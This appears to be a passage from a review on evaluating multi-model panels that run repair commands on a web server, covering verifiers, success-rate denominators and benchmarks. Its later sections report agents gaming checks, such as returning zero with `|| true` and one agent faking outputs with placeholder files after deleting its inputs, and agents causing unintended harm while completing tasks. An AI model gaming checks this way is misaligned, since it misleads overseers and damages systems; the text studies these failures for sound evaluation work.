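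Some evidence suggests that choosing a response to suit the failure works better than simply trying again. Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, tested a harness that first classifies each failure. After a timeout, it either waits and retries or switches to another tool. It repairs malformed arguments, fetches stale information again, and checks contradictory evidence against another source. Each recovery attempt uses part of a fixed budget.

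Suresh Babu and Agrawal gave a self-healing harness and four simpler methods 100 artificial tasks with simulated tools, and injected seven kinds of fault, such as timeouts, incomplete replies and outdated data. Across 9,000 runs in total, the harness completed 98.8% of its tasks, compared with 94.5% for retries alone. With only one recovery attempt allowed, the figures were 94.0% and 85.3%, and with five they were 100.0% and 99.2%. The choice of how to respond to a fault therefore mattered most when few attempts were allowed, as should be the case on a live server.

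But the simulated tools were ones such as searches, lookups and calculators, which do no damage when repeated, so the experiment can't show how much harm blind retries would do when the command is a restart or a deletion. Retrying after a timeout was reasonable in the experiment, but it is the wrong first step when a restart may already have happened.

### Who decides whether it worked

The exit status is available as soon as the command finishes and requires no extra work. A fixed test, such as loading the front page, takes longer but measures something closer to what the operator wants. The same result always produces the same verdict, and an instruction planted in a log can't change it. But the test covers only the problems its author thought of. A model reading the logs can detect something unexpected, such as a warning that the disk will soon fail, but it can also misread them.

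*MLZero* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes and runs machine-learning code, then judges success by combining the exit status with a model's judgment. The system first checks whether the program returned zero. A language model then reads the task, the code, the output and any errors, and answers FINISH or FIX. The model can reject a run that returned zero, since its instructions include a warning that code can run without errors and still fail to meet the requirements.

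This suits MLZero because an unnecessary FIX only leads to another attempt in its own workspace. On the web server, an unnecessary FIX could interrupt visitors again. A rule that requires an exit code of zero would also reject the correct reading from `systemctl status`. MLZero's default settings appear to limit what the model receives to 8,192 characters of ordinary output and 2,048 of error messages, which might leave out the line that shows whether the command succeeded.

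MLZero succeeded in 92.0% of 75 runs on the researchers' own benchmark, but that counts every run with valid predictions, however poor. On a solar power forecasting task, two successful runs had error scores of 2.27 and 0.70, where lower is better. To see what parts of the system contributed, Fang and colleagues removed its memory and outside knowledge but not the two-stage check, so the results don't show how much the check helped.

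Suresh Babu and Agrawal did measure what a separate check adds. In another experiment, they sometimes replaced a tool's correct output with a plausible wrong one that raised no error. They call it a silent failure when the system returns such an answer without noticing. The table compares this with their main test, in which faults gave some sign that the harness could detect:

| Method | Tasks completed, detectable faults | Silent failures, plausible wrong outputs |
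|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence, no recovery | 70.1% | 15.2% |
| Retries alone | 94.5% | 14.6% |
| Repeated reasoning and acting | 94.1% | 13.2% |
| Complete replanning | 93.8% | 15.5% |
| Self-healing, with a verifier | 98.8% | 0.0% |

The verifier checks whether the result is valid and supported by evidence. Without it, the self-healing method failed silently in 17.6% of cases. None of the methods without a verifier could detect these faults, so the differences among them are probably due to chance. In a separate comparison on detectable faults, the success rate was 99.3% with or without the verifier. The verifier therefore helped only when there was no other sign of a problem, as when a restart returns 0 but doesn't fix the site.

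The wrong outputs came from prepared templates, and Suresh Babu and Agrawal warn that the perfect score won't necessarily hold elsewhere. The check also raised the average number of calls per task from 1.74 to 3.12. When a live model chose the tools, 30 of 30 runs succeeded with the verifier and 29 of 30 without it, a difference of only one run.

An agent's own sense of success is a weaker guide. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, gave three small open models 200 tasks in a Bash shell. An agent had up to ten turns and was told to write "submit" when it believed the task was complete. The agents solved only 22.5% to 33.5% of the tasks. The researchers then tried to predict each run's success from four kinds of signal:

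| Model | Solved | Probability of the words it wrote | How those probabilities changed | How its internal state changed | Internal state when choosing actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 33.5% | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 30.3% | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 22.5% | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

Each score is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen successful run above a randomly chosen failed one. A coin toss would score 0.50. For two of the models, word probabilities scored little better than that. The internal state (the numbers inside the model as it works) scored higher, but even the best result would put the failed run first in about one pair out of five.

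A confidence score can also look accurate without being useful. For the DeepSeek model, the score based on word probabilities differed from the actual success rate by less than one percentage point on average, but it did not distinguish successful runs from failed ones. Giving every run about a 22% chance of success would produce the same result.

Larger models may judge their own work better. The comparison by Mammen and colleagues also leaves out the simplest method, asking the agent whether it succeeded. Companies don't normally let customers who rent their models read the models' internal state. An operator would also first have to collect runs with known outcomes, like those the researchers used to train their predictors.

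A panel could also vote on whether a command worked, but its members may all make the same mistake. One successful page request from outside is therefore stronger evidence that nginx has recovered than five votes from a panel. Some questions, such as whether an unfamiliar warning matters, may have no fixed test. A panel's opinion is then useful, as long as it is recorded as an opinion.

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes that the strength of the evidence should determine whether the system continues, continues with a warning, retries, uses a fallback, asks a person or stops. The paper gives no measurements for this proposal, but it fits the seven fields well. If the command never started because of a mistyped name, the panel can correct the name. If nginx is running but visitors still get errors, the panel needs a new diagnosis, because another restart would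 probably change nothing. If the harness finds damage elsewhere, it should stop and call a person.

For the web server, it would be sensible to have the fixed test record "yes" or "no" and let a model change a "yes" to "unknown" if it finds something suspicious in the logs. The model would not be allowed to change a "no" to a "yes". A false alarm from the model would then lead to another check rather than another restart.

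## How should success be counted over many runs?

Operators and researchers often summarize many runs with one success rate, which depends on which runs they count and what they call a success. A panel can reach 95% by running mostly commands such as `df -h /var`, which rarely fail but don't repair anything.

### One hundred deliberations

Suppose the five-model panel deliberates 100 times about the web server, each time on one command. The numbers are invented:

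- 15 deliberations end without consensus.
- The gate refuses 5 of the chosen commands.
- The other 80 commands run. Of these, 68 are observation commands, and 67 of them return zero.
- The remaining 12 change the server's state. Nine return zero and six have the intended effect, but one of those six also does harm elsewhere.

An operator could publish any of these rates:

| Rate | Count | Result |
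|---|---|---|
| Commands run that returned zero | 76 of 80 | 95% |
| Deliberations that ended in a zero exit status | 76 of 100 | 76% |
| State changes that returned zero | 9 of 12 | 75% |
| State changes with the intended effect | 6 of 12 | 50% |
| State changes with the intended effect and no harm | 5 of 12 | 42% |

All of these figures are correct. The last is less than half the first, and it matters most to an operator deciding whether to let the panel make repairs.

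It also rests on only 12 commands. A Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the true rate behind an observed proportion p from n cases:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The panel made a safe repair in five of 12 attempts, which gives a 95% interval of about 19% to 68%. Its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in five to two in three.

The 95% also depends on the mix of commands. If a second panel were as good at each kind of command but ran 40 observations and 40 state changes, its share of zero exits would fall to about 87%, although it would make about 20 effective changes instead of 6 and cause about three times as much harm. A third, equally good panel that ran 78 observations and 2 state changes would have the highest share, 98%, but make only one effective change.

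Reporting the two kinds of command separately removes this distortion. Dividing commands into finer groups can help too. *QuoteBench* (2026) used 56 tasks to test whether models' commands still work after passing through different routes to the shell. It found that models with similar totals failed on different families of command.

The operator should also count success by incident. A good repair often needs several observation commands first, so a panel that runs many of them may be working well. If the 100 deliberations came from 20 outages, the number of outages that ended with a working site and no harm would be a better measure of the panel than any rate per command.

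### Rounds in which nothing ran

Twenty of the 100 deliberations ran nothing, and leaving them out raises the share that ended with exit code 0 from 76% to 95%. The operator should publish separate counts of refusals and rounds without consensus, then have someone judge a sample of them. For example, if three of the five refused commands were dangerous and the other two would have made necessary repairs, the gate prevented three mistakes and caused two delays.

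A stricter gate removes doubtful commands from the count, so it can raise the success rate of the commands that run even if the panel is no better. A similar effect appears in *LLM-assisted Agentic Edge Intelligence Framework* (2026), which describes a system whose models write scripts to process sensor data. It calculates execution success only over the scripts that reached the last step, and most models score 100%. Yet many models had a 0% success rate at an earlier validation step, including one that failed it in all four of the system's uses.

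*Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026), a study of generated programs for construction safety, makes clear which denominator each rate uses. Of 450 scripts, 384 (85.3%) ran and 66 crashed. The silent failure rate is the share of those 384 scripts that failed silently.

### Completed tasks that did harm

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VERIHARM-BENCH*, measured how often agents complete a benign request while causing harm that the user did not intend. They call this harmful success. In one example, the user wants a script that appends one file to another and renumbers the lines. Running the script again must not append the same text twice. The agent meets that last requirement by emptying the second file.

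Two tests score each run. The agent works in a container and never sees them. After it finishes, the task test checks whether the requested result is there, and the harm test checks the final state for one particular kind of damage. A run that completes the task counts as a harmful success if the damage is present and as a safe success if it is absent, so the two rates add up to the ordinary success rate.

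Chen and colleagues started from 200 shell-script tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 reworded each task slightly, leaving something unclear or giving the agent more discretion, and wrote a matching harm test. Four other models then tried the reworded tasks, and the researchers kept a version only if one of those models both completed it and caused the harm. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 reviewed the resulting 1,046 candidates, and the 150 that scored best became the benchmark.

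They then tested four stronger agents, with one run per task:

| Agent | Task completed | Completed with harm | Completed without harm | Harmful share of completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.5-Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% | 60.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% |
| All four | 95.1% | 58.2% | 37.0% | 61.1% |

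The choice of denominator changes the ranking. Opus 5 had more harmful successes than GPT-5.5-Pro as a share of all tasks, but fewer as a share of completed tasks, because GPT-5.5-Pro completed fewer tasks. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

Neither rate includes runs that failed the task but still did the damage. Calculating from the percentages gives about 15 such runs among the 29 failures, so an operator should check for harm after failures too. The percentages for Opus 5 fit a total of 146 runs, and those for GPT-5.5-Pro fit 149, instead of 150. The five missing runs barely affect the results, but publishing counts beside the percentages would have made the gap obvious.

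Chen and colleagues chose tasks on which weaker models had already done harm, so the 58.2% does not estimate how often agents do harm in ordinary work. Human reviewers also judged only 84% of a sample of 25 benchmark tasks to be valid, meaning that the request was realistic, the harm was unintended and the test was correct. The tests also miss some harm, because each one checks only the final state for a single kind of damage. For example, a test would not detect that an agent had let every account write to a file for a minute and then restored the permissions.

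Chen and colleagues did not test any mitigation, so their study doesn't show how much a panel, a gate or a plain warning might lower the rate. Their method would still suit the web server if the operator kept the models from seeing both the outcome check and the list of what must survive.

### Scoring advice that nobody ran

*Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response* (Drammeh, 2025) reports a much more favourable result. Its multi-agent system gave "actionable" recommendations in 100% of trials, compared with 1.7% for a single agent. Drammeh did not run any of the recommended commands in the experiment.

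There was no vote either. The single agent called TinyLlama, a very small model, once for a diagnosis, a repair and a risk assessment together. The multi-agent system called the same model three times in sequence, once for each part. Both worked on one incident, in which a login service began to fail after an update. The correct answer was to return to version 2.3.0 and check the database connections.

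A formula scored the text of each answer:

quality = 0.4 × validity + 0.3 × specificity + 0.3 × correctness

Every answer got full marks for validity, so even "check logs" started at 0.4, and anything above 0.5 counted as actionable. Specificity was scored by searching for items such as version numbers and the names of command-line programs, exactly the items that the prompt for the repair step asked for. Correctness was scored by how many words an answer shared with the right one, so "do not rollback auth-service deployment to v2.3.0 or verify database connection pool" would earn full marks for correctness because it contains every word of the right answer.

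The multi-agent system averaged 0.692 and the single agent averaged 0.403. The 116 multi-agent trials showed no variation, which Drammeh treats as a sign that the system is ready for production. But he gave it the same incident each time and fixed the random seed, so the trials may be little more than one answer scored 116 times. He acknowledges that he used a single scenario and that no human experts checked the scores. The result suggests that splitting a prompt into parts gets more specific text out of a very small model, but it doesn't show that the advice would have fixed anything.

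*Execution-Based Evaluation of Natural Language to Bash and PowerShell for Incident Remediation* (2024) ran models' commands against 125 hand-written test cases and found that a command could closely match the text of the reference answer and still fail. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, passed 84% of the single-line Bash tests but only 68% of the multi-line ones.

A model can choose the right operation and still fail to do what the user asked. In *MTVA-Bench* (2026), a test of the models inside voice assistants, six of seven models earned between 82.3% and 88.7% of the points for choosing the correct operation, but between 42.4% and 73.3% for bringing about what the caller had asked for.

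### Comparing the panel with one model, and with nothing

A panel's success rate means little unless readers know how well one model would have done alone. Studies of question answering disagree on how the two compare. *DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026) found that picking the best single response from several models beat three methods of deliberation, with a win rate of 82.5%. In *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (2025), four models that proposed answers and voted did as well as or better than the strongest of them alone. These baselines differ because picking the best response still requires an answer from every model. An operator should therefore compare the panel with its best member working alone on a similar budget.

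The effect of voting can also vary between tasks in one system. *Agent Mars* (2026) simulated a settlement on Mars with and without a propose-and-vote step. Voting lowered its measure of failures from 0.10 to 0.01 in an emergency but raised it from 0.05 to 0.30 in daily operations, a difference that an average over both would have hidden.

Some faults also go away on their own. A service manager can restart nginx automatically, or a burst of traffic can end. If three of the panel's six effective changes fixed problems that would have passed within a minute anyway, only the other three should count as successes.

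*Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) compared recovery times with and without a model's help on Kubernetes, which restarts failed services by itself. Services that receive outside requests directly took 73.4 seconds to recover with the model and 75.1 seconds without it. Other services took about 23 seconds with the model and about 10 without, mainly because the model took 13 seconds to answer. Readers given only the times with the model would not have known that using it more than doubled the recovery time for these services.

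Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver (2026) say in *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* that such comparisons are rare. They argue that most claims about agents in this field can't be proved wrong, because the studies have too few runs and no control with the agent switched off. Their software plants faults, scores the agent's response against the known cause, and requires researchers to decide in advance which results would support which conclusion.

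### Repeated runs on one host

The interval of 19% to 68% assumes that the 12 state changes were independent. On one web server they would not be, because they share its disk, configuration and faults. For example, deleting logs early can make every later restart more likely to work.

*CoAgent* (2026) gives an example from a live Kubernetes cluster. One agent was repairing services that ran a faulty version while another was preparing a test copy of one of them. The second agent read the version number before the first had corrected it, so it built the copy from the faulty version. Neither agent had reasoned badly, and no alert would fire until the copy received traffic. If an operator had counted these as independent runs, the second would have looked like a success.

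The correction for correlated votes also works for runs. n runs count as about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones, where m is the number of runs per host and ρ is now the correlation between outcomes on the same host. If the 12 changes came from four hosts with three on each, and ρ = 0.5, they would count as 12 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 6, and the interval would widen to about 14% to 76%. If all 12 came from one host, no correction would make it possible to estimate how the panel would do on another.

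Repeating a test question has the same limitation. It shows how consistent a model is, but trying a new question is more informative. Kaushal and Singh's 810 evaluations came from 270 questions, each run three times, and the 150 tasks in the harmful-success benchmark came from 97 originals. *Task-Aware Harness Provisioning for LLM Agents in Mission-Critical Infrastructure Operations* (2026) repeated each condition three times on recorded scenarios that never change, so the repeats measured only the model's own randomness.

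### When the exit status becomes a goal

Exit statuses become a problem when a developer uses them as a score, either by showing the panel its success rate so far or by training the models on those statuses.

If every exit code of zero earns one point, then at the rates in the example an observation command earns 0.99 points on average and a state change earns 0.75. The command `true` does nothing but earns a full point every time, because it always returns zero. Adding `|| true` to a command also hides its failure, so `systemctl restart nginx || true` returns zero even if nginx does not start. Training models on this score could therefore teach them to stop repairing the server.

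Developers of terminal agents already guard against some of this. During training, *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) subtracts points for steps such as `true`, `exit 0`, a plain delay, or a script that only prints fixed text. The rules only subtract points, because a model could learn to exploit a bonus. But a panel could still run `systemctl status nginx` repeatedly without a penalty, because that command reads the machine's state.

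*ANTE* (2026) trains a terminal agent to predict whether each command will exit with status zero, but rewards its decisions based on the outcome of the whole task. This encourages the agent to anticipate failures without discouraging it from running useful commands that might fail.

Outside training, a harness can show the panel what changed on the host. *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy* (2026) tested single models that direct visitors among several servers using four permitted actions, one of which is to do nothing. The harness measures the servers again half a second after each action and includes the executed actions in the next prompt. But it calculates error rates over two minutes, so if the second measurement uses the same window, it mostly covers the time before the action. A panel shown that measurement could reject a repair that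 had worked.

Agents have tried to pass the check without doing the task. *Tmax* (2026) describes the training of TMAX-9B, the small model that wrote the candidate commands in the selector study by Kang and colleagues. A light review after training found two clear cases of this. In one, the agent accidentally deleted the documents it was meant to process. It then created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the results by hand, because it reasoned that the evaluation probably checked only the final state. Both attempts scored zero.

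Two cases from a light check aren't enough to estimate a rate. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) makes such behaviour easier to count by adding monitors to 89 terminal tasks to record when an agent opens a hidden solution or the tests. The monitors miss every other kind of cheating, so the reported rates are minimums. Another known trick is ending a program before any test runs, and *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) deliberately uses a training environment that allows it. None of these studies measured a voting panel that drifted towards harmless status commands. The arithmetic implies that risk, but apparently nobody has tested it.

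### The closest experiment, and the one that is missing

*SHIELDS* comes closest to covering the whole loop. It tries to fix problems found on Linux virtual machines by OpenSCAP, a program that compares a computer's settings with security rules. Two reviewing agents must both approve a fix before another agent carries it out with shell commands, and OpenSCAP then checks that setting again. If a reviewer rejects the fix or the check fails, the finding is sent back with an explanation, for up to three attempts.

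The experiment used six models on three machines, which had about 25, 80 and 250 findings. The best result was 73% of findings fixed. The counting is good because it checks success with a separate scan instead of the exit status, and because findings that the system skipped as too dangerous stay in the denominator as unresolved.

The 73% figure is from the best of 18 combinations of model and machine. The main results count refusals, rejected plans and failed fixes together as "unresolved". The scan checks whether a setting is now correct, but it doesn't check whether the machine's services still work. The same model filled every role, so the reviewers probably shared many of the proposer's mistakes. Their contribution is unknown because no comparison was run without them. They approved a plan rather than an exact command. Nobody was using the machines during the tests.

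Other studies make comparisons that *SHIELDS* lacks. He and Yu compared panels of reviewers against a single reviewer, but they scored approvals rather than effects on a host. *When Do Decision Models Help LLM-Driven Network Discovery?* (2026) compares commands that pass a decision layer with commands that run unchecked, but these are network scanner commands, meant to observe rather than repair.

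An experiment on the full loop could work like this:

1. Prepare many servers with different planted faults, such as a full disk, a broken configuration or a blocked port. Start each run from a clean copy.
2. Give the same faults and the same visitor traffic to a panel, its best member alone, an automatic restart, and a server that nobody touches. *ARBITER* (2026), which tested automated repairs on a live four-machine cluster, held faults and demand equal in this way.
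3. Have the panel vote on exact shell commands, and send each chosen command through the same gate as the single model's.
4. Write the outcome checks and harm tests beforehand, and hide them from the models.
5. Publish every count, including refusals, timeouts and rounds without consensus. Make the main result the share of faults repaired without harm within a fixed time.

If the single model repaired 42% of faults safely and the panel 60%, the experiment would need about 120 independent faults in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Measuring rare harm takes more runs. If a panel did no harm in 100 independent runs, its true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3%, and lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 runs without harm.
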